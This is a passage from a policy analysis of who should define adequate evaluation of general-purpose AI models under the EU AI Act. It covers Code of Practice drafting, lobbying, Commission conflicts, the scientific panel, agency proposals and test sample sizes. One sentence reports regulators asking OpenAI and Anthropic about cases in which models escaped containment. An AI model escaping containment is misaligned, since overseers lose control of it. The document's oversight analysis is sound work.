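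| Adequacy opinion on a code | No vote; can question the Commission | Advise through the AI Board | Can help draft the code and can decline to sign it | Can support the drafting |
| Guidelines | No vote; can question the Commission | Advise through the AI Board; can ask for an update | Can comment if consulted; can defend another reading in court | Can comment if consulted |
| Harmonised standard | Can lodge a formal objection | Vote on the Commission's request; can lodge a formal objection | Can help write it through national bodies; need not follow it | Can comment during the public enquiry; can request a copy once the Commission cites it |

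Anyone living in the EU can also request documents that the Commission holds on any of these instruments. The Commission can refuse in order to protect trade secrets, an investigation or an unfinished decision, and the applicant can then go to the Ombudsman or the General Court. This is often a campaign group's only legal remedy, because private parties can normally sue only over an act that changes their own legal position. A rule on model testing changes the legal position of providers but not of the people a badly tested model might harm.

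### Where Parliament is weakest

Common rules on evaluation would be an implementing act, which Parliament cannot veto. If Parliament thought a draft went beyond the Commission's powers, the Commission would have to review it and explain its decision, but could then adopt it unchanged. Parliament can veto delegated acts for purely political reasons, with the votes of 361 of its 720 members, but the Commission has no power to set evaluation methods by delegated act.

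Parliament has the least power over the adequacy opinion, the guidelines and the AI Office's informal texts, which supply nearly all the existing detail on evaluations. If most MEPs thought 20 business days was too short to test a model for biological risks, they could pass a resolution, but nobody would have to act on it. They could try to put a longer period into the AI Act, but only the Commission can propose an amendment.

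Member states have also lost some influence. Under the original Article 56, reproduced by SpringLex (2024), a committee of their representatives would have voted on any act giving a code general validity. The Commission can issue an adequacy opinion without such a vote.

Parliament has not used its Treaty right to sue the Commission for failing to act. It could do so over the missing standardisation request for GPAI models. In *Sweden v Commission* (T-521/14, 2015), the General Court held that the Commission had broken the law by missing a deadline to set criteria for chemicals that disrupt hormones. A case about the AI Act would be harder to win, because "without undue delay" is vaguer than a date and the Commission could point to the words "as applicable".

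The secretariats of two European Parliament committees, on the internal market and on civil liberties, have also asked for observer status on the AI Board, according to the minutes of the Board's session of 24 March 2025 (European Commission, *AI Board meeting*, 2025). The Board decided to "further analyse the request". The Commission's page about the Board lists the European Data Protection Supervisor and the non-EU countries of the European Economic Area as observers, but still not Parliament. Moldova attended as an observer for the first time in September 2026, according to The Watcher Post's *AI Board, focus su AI Act e cybersecurity* (2026).

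### How open was the drafting of the Code?

The Code's drafting was open by the standards of technical rule-making, with published drafts and about 1,000 participants. *From Code to Compliance* (Soder and Prović, 2025) suggested that the process could be a "more accessible and legitimate alternative" to standardisation bodies, where fees can keep smaller organisations out. It also warned of tokenism, where organisers invite people to take part but pay little attention to them.

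Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl, which both monitor lobbying, thought the providers had received most of the attention. In a study published on 30 April 2025 and based on interviews and lobby papers, they concluded that technology companies "enjoyed structural advantages" in the drafting and had "weakened the rules around advanced AI", as Kroet reported. Two months later, Nemitz and Oueslati (2025), in *How US Firms Are Weakening the EU AI Code of Practice*, accused the Commission of giving a few leading US companies privileged access as the process neared its end.

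The claim about access is well founded, since the chairs themselves reported holding workshops for providers. These had a practical purpose, because providers know best how their own tests work. But the workshops also gave the companies an extra chance to argue for weaker rules.

It is harder to show that access changed the text. The best candidate for such a change is external evaluation, which industry bodies opposed and the drafters later narrowed. That fits the study's conclusion, but the drafters may have accepted the legal argument that the Act does not require outside testers. Not every company got what it wanted. Corporate Europe Observatory's *Coded for Privileged Access* quotes a confidential paper in which Meta called the second draft "regulatory overreach", and Meta never signed the final version.

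Besides the pressure from companies, the US Mission to the EU wrote to the Commission to oppose the Code, according to Kroet. *Conflicted consultants influencing EU's AI Code* (Kroet, 2025) reports that in June 2025 the same two campaign groups prepared a complaint to the Ombudsman, alleging that consultancies the Commission had hired to support the drafting had conflicts of interest. The AI Office had looked for independence when it chose the 13 chairs and vice-chairs, but that is less reassuring if the people supporting them were not independent.

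### The MEPs' protests

Some of the MEPs who had negotiated the AI Act objected twice. In March 2025, after the third draft, a group of them wrote that the Code was "completely reinterpreting and narrowing" what the legislature had agreed, and called this a "dangerous, undemocratic move", according to ANSA (2025). Marietje Schaake, a former MEP and one of the Code's chairs, told Fortune (2025) that the drafters looked forward to engaging with everyone on the final version.

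The second protest came in July, just before publication. A cross-party group of EU lawmakers sent the Commission written questions about "the last-minute removal of key areas", including public transparency, and about weaker provisions on assessing and mitigating risk (Bertuzzi (2025), *AI Act code of practice draws 'great concern' from EU lawmakers*). The group included Axel Voss, Brando Benifei, Michael McNamara, Sergey Lagodinsky and Kim van Sparrentak (Andrews, *European Commission receives final version of General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*). They asked how the Commission could consider due process to have been respected when nobody had consulted Parliament on the changes, although "most providers reportedly received the full text of the final draft".

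The MEPs wrote "reportedly", so they apparently could not confirm this. If true, the Commission may have wanted to find out before publishing the text whether companies would sign it. That would have given the companies leverage, since a code that no major provider signed would have embarrassed the Commission.

A coalition of civil society groups and academics made the same complaint about transparency that week, according to MLex's *Civil society, academics ask to enhance transparency in EU code* (2025). Under the final Code, signatories must publish summaries of their safety frameworks and model reports only insofar as this is necessary to assess or mitigate systemic risks. This matters for evaluations because outside scientists may never learn how many times a company tried to get dangerous instructions out of its model, and so could not tell the AI Office that the number was too low.

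The Commission does not seem to have answered the MEPs' questions in public. On publication day, Executive Vice-President Virkkunen described the Code as "co-designed by AI stakeholders" and "aligned with their needs". This was unlikely to reassure people who thought some stakeholders had more influence over the Code than others. Three weeks later, the Commission found that the Code covered the Act's obligations. That addressed the charge that the Code narrowed the Act, at least in the Commission's view, but not the question of who saw the final draft. The MEPs also could not point to a broken rule because, as Ebers had objected, the Act contains hardly any procedure for drafting a code.

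Benifei and McNamara nevertheless supported the final Code. According to CADE Project's *European Parliament working group welcomes GPAI Code of Practice finalisation*, they acknowledged that lobbying and geopolitics had shaped the drafting, but thought the Code still struck a balance and urged all providers to sign. Benifei, who seems to have preferred a weakened code to none, told Andrews that providers had "obtained important concessions" and so had no excuse not to uphold it.

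Industry made the opposite complaint. In a press release quoted by Andrews, Boniface de Champris of the Computer & Communications Industry Association said that the final Code was still too prescriptive and went beyond the Act. Nearly 50 large European companies, including Airbus, ASML and Mercedes-Benz, had asked for a two-year pause the week before (Dawn (2025)). The Commission refused to delay the duties on GPAI models.

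Each side can be right about different provisions of the Code, so complaints from both do not prove that it is balanced. The Code requires external evaluators, which the Act does not. It also lets providers define acceptable risk, which is hard to reconcile with a law meant to protect the public from them.

The Commission has since shown that it can involve legislators more without a change to the law on drafting codes. According to the Commission, the chairs of a later code, on labelling AI-generated content, presented a second draft at the AI Board's March 2026 meeting that incorporated contributions from MEPs and member states.

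### One institution, many roles

The Commission appointed the people who drafted the Code and then judged whether their text was adequate. It also issues guidelines interpreting the Act, investigates providers and fines them. *The AI Act's GPAI Code* contrasts this with the GDPR, which independent national authorities enforce, and points out that the Act leaves the AI Office a lot of discretion.

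The Commission also promotes the AI industry. In June 2026 it appointed a Special Envoy for Industrial AI to encourage companies to use the technology. In the autumn, the AI Office itself invited European AI providers to present their products to a network of innovation hubs. The Commission negotiates trade agreements for the EU, including with the United States, where most of the leading model providers are based.

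These roles could distort the Commission's decisions on evaluation. It might accept a weak evaluation from a US company to avoid American tariffs. It might be gentler with Mistral because Europe has few other frontier developers, or defend a poor method because it had already endorsed the Code that allows that method. Outsiders would struggle to detect any of this. For example, the AI Office could give a credible technical reason for accepting 30 attempts at a dangerous task instead of insisting on 300, whatever its motive was.

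Some evidence suggests that the Commission weighs these interests together. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* (Uuk, 2026) summarises a New York Times report that President von der Leyen and her commissioners had not decided whether to tighten AI regulation, given the possible economic and geopolitical harm. Weighing such harm is legitimate when proposing a law, but it is a problem if the same people also decide whether a particular company has obeyed one. However, there is no public evidence that trade has influenced a decision about an evaluation, and the Commission has been preparing investigations of two American companies despite Trump's threats.

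EU data protection law guards against this kind of conflict. In *Commission v Germany* (C-518/07, 2010), which the Commission brought, the Court of Justice ruled that German states could not supervise their data protection authorities, partly because a state government might favour companies important to its economy. But the Court was applying a directive that required those authorities to have "complete independence", and the AI Act contains no such requirement for the AI Office.

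#### "The Commission answers to Parliament"

Parliament can dismiss the Commission, but only as a whole and by a two-thirds majority of the votes cast. It seems very unlikely that MEPs would do this over a technical choice such as a sample size. Public criticism and the budget are more realistic tools. Voss, who belongs to the same party as von der Leyen, said in the autumn of 2026 that enforcement of the AI Act was "not on the level" he would like. Parliament and the Council decide the EU budget together, so Parliament can influence whether the AI Office gets the 38 extra posts it has asked for. That affects how many evaluations the Office can check, but not which methods it accepts.

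#### "The courts review its decisions"

Article 101 gives the Court unlimited jurisdiction over fines, so judges can cancel, reduce or increase them. However, they do not replace the Commission's assessment of complex scientific questions with their own. They check that the evidence is accurate, reliable and complete, and that the Commission has made no manifest error. If the Commission decided that a provider needed 300 attempts per task and explained why, a court would be unlikely to conclude that 150 would have been enough.

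Judges are stricter about procedure. In *Technische Universität München* (C-269/90, 1991), a university wanted to import a Japanese electron microscope duty-free. The Commission refused, on the advice of a group of experts. The Court declared the decision invalid, in part because nothing showed that the experts knew enough about chemistry, biology and geography to judge what the university needed. A provider could cite this case if the Commission dismissed its biological evaluations without consulting a biologist.

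Court review also mainly protects against decisions that are too strict. A provider can challenge such a decision, but if the AI Office accepts a poor evaluation, there may be no decision to challenge and nobody entitled to bring a case.

#### "Competition law works the same way"

In competition cases, the Commission also writes guidelines, investigates companies and fines them. The lift manufacturer Schindler argued that only a court should be able to impose such fines. The Court of Justice rejected this argument in 2013 (C-501/11 P) because judges can fully review both the law and the facts in the Commission's decisions.

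Judges have sometimes examined the Commission's methods closely in competition cases. In 2009, the Commission fined Intel €1.06 billion over rebates to computer manufacturers, after testing whether an equally efficient competitor could have matched them. The General Court found errors in that test and annulled the fine in 2022, and the Court of Justice upheld the judgment in 2024. The Commission could expect similar scrutiny if it fined an AI provider based on its own evaluation of a model. However, a model may be obsolete after a year, and the Intel case took 15 years.

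The comparison with competition law fails for people who want stricter enforcement. Anyone with a legitimate interest can file a competition complaint and, if the Commission rejects it, challenge the rejection in court. Under the AI Act, only companies that build on a GPAI provider's models have a right to complain about that provider, and the Commission does not have to respond with a decision.

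Others have to rely on public pressure. In November 2026, three civil society organisations, joined by two MEPs and several researchers, published an open letter to EU leaders (Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*). They called for full enforcement, including fines if necessary. They also called for the EU to build the capacity to verify evaluation results, because the most demanding obligations depend on what providers declare about themselves.

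### The scientific panel

The scientific panel could supply some of the independent judgement that the AI Office's position makes desirable. However, the Commission appointed the panel's 60 members only on 1 June 2026, almost nine months after applications closed (artificialintelligenceact.eu, *The Scientific Panel of Independent Experts*, 2026), so the panel had no part in drafting or assessing the Code.

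*Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/454* sets out how the panel works. Members serve renewable two-year terms and publish their declarations of interest. They may not be employed by an AI provider or have a contract with one that could affect their independence. Because the rule concerns the expert's own job and contracts, it does not clearly cover an expert whose employer tests models for providers.

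The panel has no power over providers. If it needs information from one, at least a third of its members (20 of 60) must support a request to the AI Office, which can refuse if it gives reasons. A formal alert about a dangerous model needs a majority (31 members). The Office must deal with the alert within two weeks but can close it without further action, and the regulation does not expressly require the Office to explain why.

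The panel also depends on the Commission in smaller ways. The AI Office and the Joint Research Centre run its secretariat, which must agree to the panel's rules of procedure. The Commission appoints the chair on the panel's recommendation and chooses which experts work on which task. Experts can prepare an alert on their own initiative, but the regulation provides payment only for work that the Office has requested. The panel's opinions are public unless they would reveal trade secrets, confidential business information or "strategic interests of the Union". The last exception is broad enough to raise concerns about the influence of trade policy.

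Some panel members have other relevant roles. Yoshua Bengio and Matthias Samwald each chaired a working group on the Code. They know its evaluation rules better than almost anyone, but they would be judging their own work if the panel reviewed those rules. The European Commission's list of members, last updated in November 2026, also includes Alessandro Abate, the Commission's lead scientific adviser.

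In its first six months, the panel mostly organised its work and responded to the summer's incidents. It held a special meeting with Virkkunen on 9 October and then contributed questions to the AI Office's requests to OpenAI and Anthropic, according to the European Commission's *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting*. The Office asked the companies about every case in which a model had escaped containment and what they had changed as a result. When the panel met on 23 November, it was still deciding what its work on evaluations would cover. The Commission's account mentions no formal alert.

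The panel could gain influence by publishing a clear opinion on evaluation methods. In *Pfizer* (T-13/99, 2002), a case about antibiotics in animal feed, the EU's judges held that an institution may depart from the scientific opinion it has obtained, but only if it gives reasons of a comparable scientific level. If the panel recommended 300 attempts and the AI Office accepted 30, the Office would have to justify the lower number at least as carefully as the panel had justified its recommendation.

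### The AI Board and the advisory forum

Each member state chooses its own representative on the AI Board, so the Board's members have a better political mandate than the scientists. But the members cannot compel anyone to do anything, and since the Omnibus they no longer help decide whether a code is adequate.

Several members of the Board called for more consultation of member states and longer consultation periods, according to the minutes of March 2025. They also welcomed the changes in the Code's third draft. The AI Office scheduled its briefing on that draft for 3 April, four days after the deadline for participants' comments.

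The Board itself is also hard to hold to account, because those minutes do not attribute these opinions to any country. Members agreed that anyone who wanted their position on the record would have to say so during the meeting. A national parliament therefore cannot easily find out whether its government asked for stricter evaluations.

The Board had met ten times by late 2026. In September it discussed the Commission's enforcement work. The European Commission's *AI Board holds its tenth meeting* reports that the November agenda included AI capabilities and incidents, but also industrial uptake, support for small companies and tests of autonomous vehicles. The Board therefore combines some of the same roles as the Commission. It also adopted new rules under which it will elect its chair for two years. The country holding the Council's rotating presidency chaired the November meeting. A chair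 with a longer term may find it easier to follow up on the Board's requests.

Apart from its assessment of the GPAI Code, the Board has endorsed little about evaluating models. Its standards sub-group has asked national delegations what future standardisation requests should cover, which gives governments a way to press for the missing request on GPAI models.

Civil society's formal place is in the advisory forum, which the Commission appointed on the same day as the scientific panel. In November 2026, the forum elected one co-chair for commercial interests and one for non-commercial interests, and considered AI companions and AI agents as possible topics for its advice. It would also advise on any standardisation request on GPAI evaluations.

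## Which body is best placed to define adequate evaluation?

The body that defines adequate evaluation needs expertise, speed, independence from AI companies and day-to-day politics, accountability to the public, and rules that are easy to revise. No candidate has all five, partly because these requirements conflict. For example, if officials can rewrite a text in a week, nobody outside has time to object.

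### The candidates

The AI Office can act faster than any other body when it uses guidance. For example, the Commission's guidelines focus on models that work with language, which leaves the status of ESM3, a protein biology model, unclear. *The Case for ESM3 as a General-Purpose AI Model with Systemic Risk* (2026) points out that the Commission could widen the definition on its own. In early 2025, *The AI Act's GPAI Code* similarly suggested that a regularly updated code might suit AI better than formal standards.

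In *Regulating General Purpose AI in the EU*, Torchio and Goodger (2025) called the final Code an acceptable compromise, but they wanted the Commission to adopt guidelines for drafting future codes and to hire many more technical experts. They cited as an example the UK's AI Security Institute, which had 250 employees; the AI Office's safety team has 38.

The main objection to guidance is that the Commission can loosen it as easily as tighten it. If the Commission loosened the guidance under US trade pressure, neither Parliament nor the member states could block the change.

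A binding act would partly meet this objection, because other institutions could vote on it or veto it and providers could sue. It would also apply to companies that have not signed the Code. The Ada Lovelace Institute has argued for common specifications, one form of binding act, on questions that standards do not cover. However, the Commission cannot yet adopt them for GPAI models. The same officials would still write the text under the same political pressure, and every revision would have to repeat the full procedure.

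The white paper *Standards for trustworthy AI in the European Union* (2026) makes the case for CEN and CENELEC. It argues that standards turn abstract values into requirements, tests and records that others can check and repeat, and can do so even while much about models and data remains uncertain. But it acknowledges that mature, shared methods are still emerging, which is a particular problem for frontier models. *Lost in Vagueness* (2025) found that work on robustness standards, which concern how well AI copes with errors and unexpected inputs, largely left out general-purpose models. CEN and CENELEC are less exposed to trade politics than the Commission, but many of their experts work for companies with an interest in the result. Their first standard under the Act took 41 months to gain legal effect.

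The scientific panel knows more about frontier models than most standards committees and has stricter rules on conflicts of interest. It could also publish a recommendation long before a committee agreed on a standard. But its members have no mandate to decide how much risk the public should accept. The European Commission can also appoint panel members without an open call to test models on its behalf. The same expert could therefore recommend a method, use it to test a model and later advise on whether it had worked.

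International standards from ISO and IEC could let a provider test its model once for every market, but European voters have little influence over those bodies. The national AI institutes, some of which already test frontier models, may be a better source of expertise. They have had an international network since November 2024, and the AI Office represents the EU in it. The network could help the Office compare and improve methods quickly. Its members answer to their own governments, however, so the Commission could borrow their methods but should not let them decide what EU law requires.

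### Should there be an independent agency?

During the negotiations on the AI Act, MEPs proposed an independent AI Office with its own legal personality, funding and staff, accountable to Parliament and the Council (PYMNTS, *MEPs push for new office to enforce the EU's AI rulebook*). DIGITAL SME, an association of small technology companies, supported the idea in *The case for an EU AI Agency*. The legislature instead made the Office part of the Commission and left the question of an agency to the 2029 review.

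Zenner and Koomen (2026), in *Closing the EU Enforcement Gap*, want to create an agency sooner. They would convert an existing body that manages EU programmes on health and digital technology into a Digital Enforcement Agency. The agency would have 450 to 500 staff, including 140 for GPAI models and data processing, or about ten for each company it supervised. Those companies would pay fees to help fund it and could appeal to an internal board before going to court. Outside advisers would have to register their past and present business with supervised companies. Zenner heads the office of Axel Voss, according to Euronews' *EU needs European digital agency to close enforcement gap, experts say* (2026). Voss was among the MEPs who protested against the last-minute changes to the Code.

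The best argument for an agency is that it would be harder to pressure. If the agency made the decisions, the Commission could no longer offer the United States leniency towards an American company, and there would be less reason to threaten the Commission.

*The case for a European Union digital enforcement authority* (2026), from the Brussels think tank Bruegel, makes the same argument but recommends an agency only for the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms. Bruegel considers AI law too unstable for one. The Commission's 2021 proposal for the AI Act had no rules for GPAI models, and the Commission proposed amending the Act before all of it applied. An agency would also take away experts the Commission needs to write better laws.

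Zenner and Koomen reply that the relevant parts of the Act will have been in force for two years by 2028, when the next EU budget period starts. This answers the concern about the law better than the concern about the technology, because evaluation methods may still be changing every few months in 2028. But this would be a problem for every candidate, and an agency with 140 specialists might cope with it better than the present AI Office.

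According to both papers, EU law permits such an agency if the legislature strictly limits its discretion. Bruegel sees less legal risk for the AI Act than for the Digital Markets Act because the AI Act is mainly a product law that leaves its enforcer little discretion. That reasoning is doubtful for Article 55, which gives the enforcer almost no criteria for judging whether an evaluation was adequate. Zenner and Koomen admit that their design would reduce the constitutional tension without fully resolving it.

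Neither paper proposes letting an agency write evaluation rules alone. Zenner and Koomen would give the agency power to investigate and impose fines but leave policy to the Commission. For online platforms, Bruegel proposes that the Commission set broad principles and the agency define metrics and audit standards. EU financial law already divides the work in a similar way.

### How EU financial law divides the work

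Three EU agencies, for banking, insurance and securities markets, draft what financial law calls regulatory technical standards. Despite the name, these are binding law, unlike the voluntary standards of CEN and CENELEC. European Union's *Regulation (EU) No 1093/2010* (2010), which created the European Banking Authority (EBA), sets out the procedure:

1. Parliament and the Council pass a law that calls for a standard on a specific subject. The standard must be technical and may "not imply strategic decisions or policy choices".
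2. The agency writes a draft. It normally has to consult the public, analyse costs and benefits, and ask a group of stakeholders for advice. It publishes a summary of the comments and explains how it used them.
3. The agency's board, on which the heads of national supervisory authorities vote, approves the draft and sends it to the Commission, with copies to Parliament and the Council.
4. The Commission has three months to decide. If it wants changes, it must return the draft with its reasons, and the agency has six weeks to respond. The Commission may then adopt its own version or reject the standard.
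5. Once the Commission has adopted the standard as a delegated act, Parliament or the Council can still veto it, as with other delegated acts.

The Commission can overrule the agency, but it must explain why in a letter that also goes to Parliament and the Council. For example, A&O Shearman's *EC decides not to endorse EBA amendments to RTS on own funds* (2026) reports that in summer 2026 the Council published a letter in which the Commission refused to endorse an EBA draft on when banks must apply for permission to reduce their capital. If the Commission weakened an agency's draft on AI evaluations to please a trading partner, outsiders could at least compare the two versions.

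The agencies also issue guidelines. National supervisors have two months to say whether they will follow a new guideline, and the agencies publish the names of those that will not. Anyone can submit a question about how to apply the rules, and the agencies publish their non-binding answers. This is much more open than the AI Office's practice of explaining its views to companies in the Signatory Taskforce. Each agency's chair appears before Parliament at least once a year, and each agency must answer Parliament's questions within five weeks.

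The weakness of this model is the amount of law it produces. Between 2019 and 2024, the legislature gave the Commission about 430 mandates for detailed financial rules. In October 2025, the Commission put 115 of them on hold, according to Regulation Tomorrow's *European Commission deprioritises non-essential Level 2 acts* (2025). The European Commission's *De-prioritisation of Level 2 acts in financial services legislation* warns of compliance costs and of the resources that Parliament and the Council need to examine so many texts. Their right to object is of little use if they don't have time to read the rules. Late drafts can also cause delays. In 2021, the Commission postponed a package of 13 standards on sustainable finance, partly because they were long and technical and the agencies had submitted them late, as CMS Law-Now reported.

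### What it would take to copy the model

The legislature would first have to let the Commission adopt delegated acts on evaluation methods under Article 55, specify what those acts may cover, and make the essential choices itself. Otherwise the drafting agency would have to make policy, which the financial model forbids and EU case law restricts.

Someone outside the Commission would have to write the drafts, because otherwise the Commission would be reviewing its own work. This excludes the AI Office, which is part of the Commission. Zenner and Koomen's agency could write them if the legislature added drafting to its tasks. The scientific panel would be a cheaper choice, but it would need a budget and a secretariat separate from the Commission's.

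The banking model also requires a board to vote on the rules. In banking, the national supervisors on the board know the companies and have to apply the rules they vote for, but GPAI models have no national supervisors. The AI Board could vote instead, though its members represent governments and few of them test AI models.

Finally, a new agency would take time to set up. The EU established its Anti-Money Laundering Authority in June 2024 and expects it to be fully operational about four years later. Bruegel estimates that an agency for online platforms would take three to four years to set up.

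### When is an external evaluator independent enough?

Suppose a provider wants to hire an evaluator that did paid consulting work for it eight months ago. The Code requires the evaluator to be independent but does not settle whether this one is. The EU could answer that question in four ways, and an actual case shows how long each might take.

The AI Office is developing a score for evaluators' independence and could give this evaluator a low score because of its recent contract. But the Office's views, which the European Commission published in October 2026, are provisional, and the provider could still argue that the contract was too small to matter.

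The implementing regulation of July 2026 is binding and deals with nearly the same question, but only for experts whom the Commission appoints. The Commission must consider contracts from at least the previous year, so the consulting work would count against this evaluator but not rule it out. Preparations had begun by April 2025, when the Network of Evaluators discussed relevant questions. The Commission later consulted on a draft, and the Future of Life Institute's head of European policy commented on it in April 2026 (Uuk (2026), in *Feedback on the Draft Implementing Regulation on Evaluations and Enforcement Proceedings*). The Commission adopted the final text on 20 July.

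In a harmonised standard, JTC 21 could require a minimum period between consulting for a provider and evaluating its models. But some members might work for companies that hire evaluators or for consultancies that want such work. To reach consensus, they might settle for a duty to disclose the consulting contract.

The EU has used this route for a similar question about banks. The Digital Operational Resilience Act of December 2022 requires some financial companies to let testers attack their live computer systems, and to use external testers for at least every third test. Three agencies drafted the detailed rules, including the criteria for testers, in agreement with the European Central Bank. The European Commission adopted the resulting rules on 13 February 2025 as *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2025/1190*, which appeared in the Official Journal on 18 June, 30 months after the Act.

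| Route | Who drafts | Who votes | Who can block it | Who can sue | Time in the actual case |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guidance | AI Office | Nobody outside the Commission | Nobody | Nobody directly; a fined provider can dispute it in court | About 4 months, for provisional views |
| Implementing act | Commission | Committee of member states | The committee | Member states, Parliament, Council and directly affected providers | 3 to 4 months from consultation to adoption |
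| Harmonised standard | JTC 21 | National standardisation bodies | The Commission, by refusing to cite it | Mainly member states and EU institutions, against the citation | 41 months from request to citation |
| Financial model | EU agency | The agency's board | Commission, Parliament or Council | Member states, Parliament, Council and directly affected companies | 30 months from law to publication |

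These times start at different points. The AI Office can issue guidance now, but the Commission would probably need a new legal power to write binding rules for evaluators that providers hire. The Digital Omnibus took about eight months from proposal to entry into force. If another amendment went as quickly, an implementing act could follow about a year after the amendment was proposed. The financial model would take at least 38 months, nearly as long as the first harmonised standard, and longer if the EU had to set up an agency first.

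Rules on evaluators' financial ties and ownership should need updating less often than most other rules on evaluation, because a consulting contract creates the same conflict of interest whether the model under test is from 2026 or 2029. That makes them good candidates for a binding act. The skills an evaluator needs will change faster, so the AI Office could update the skill requirements through guidance.

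Under the rules for banks, a bank may hire testers who don't meet all the criteria if it shows that no fully qualified testers were available and reduces the additional risks. The supervising authority checks the testers against the criteria. Under the Code, a provider that cannot find qualified external evaluators can go ahead without them if it justifies this to the AI Office.

### Can values be separated from methods?

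The EU could also divide the larger question as it did in the bank rules, where the legislature decided how often banks need outside testers and the agencies worked out who qualifies. For AI, Parliament and the Council could decide how much risk is acceptable, or set limits within which the Commission decides by binding act. Experts would then choose the test methods, and the AI Office's guidance would cover whatever changes monthly, such as new ways of getting around a model's refusals.

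BEUC's proposal to keep ethical values out of standards points to the same conclusion. *Is your AI Model Accurate Enough?* (2026) adds the practical reason that EU standardisation typically avoids hard questions of value.

Even if the legislature sets the limit, the experts' choice of test can decide whether a model passes. Suppose the law says that a model must not complete a certain dangerous task in more than 1% of attempts, and experts design a test that a model passes if it never completes the task. A model with a true success rate of 2% should fail, but in a test of 30 attempts it would pass with a probability of 0.98^30, or about 55%. With 300 attempts, the probability would be about 0.2%.

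The legislature could prevent this by also deciding how often a test may miss a dangerous model. For example, it could require that a model that succeeds in 2% of attempts pass the test no more than 5% of the time. The experts would then need at least 149 attempts, because 0.98^149 is just under 5%. They could still save money through better test design, but not by accepting a greater chance of error.

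Limits like these are not enough, because the success rate also depends on elicitation. The legislature could describe the attacker's skills, time and budget, as the Code does for attacks on a provider's security. Experts would then have to decide whether such an attacker could use a particular technique, and they would sometimes disagree, especially about techniques only a few weeks old. Experts may also affect the result when they decide how much access testers get.

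Banks' testers face the same problem, and the rules address it partly by involving outsiders in each test. A specialist firm independent of the bank describes the likely attackers and scenarios, and the testers and officials comment on its draft. The public authority also checks the choice of testers and other important decisions. Active testing should last at least 12 weeks, three times the 20 business days that the Code gives as an example for AI models. The AI Office could similarly help decide which attackers a provider's testers must imitate. But the bank rules recommend at least two test managers for each test, so the Office could probably do this only for the most capable models.

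Separating values from methods is hardest when people disagree about what to measure. To test for harmful manipulation, one team might count everyone who changes their mind after talking to a model, while another counts only people the model persuaded with false claims. Both are measurement methods, but choosing between them means deciding what counts as manipulation.

Experts should therefore have to report any choice between reasonable methods that would change which models pass. Under the financial model, the agency could list these choices alongside its draft, so that Parliament and the Council would know what they were accepting if they did not object.
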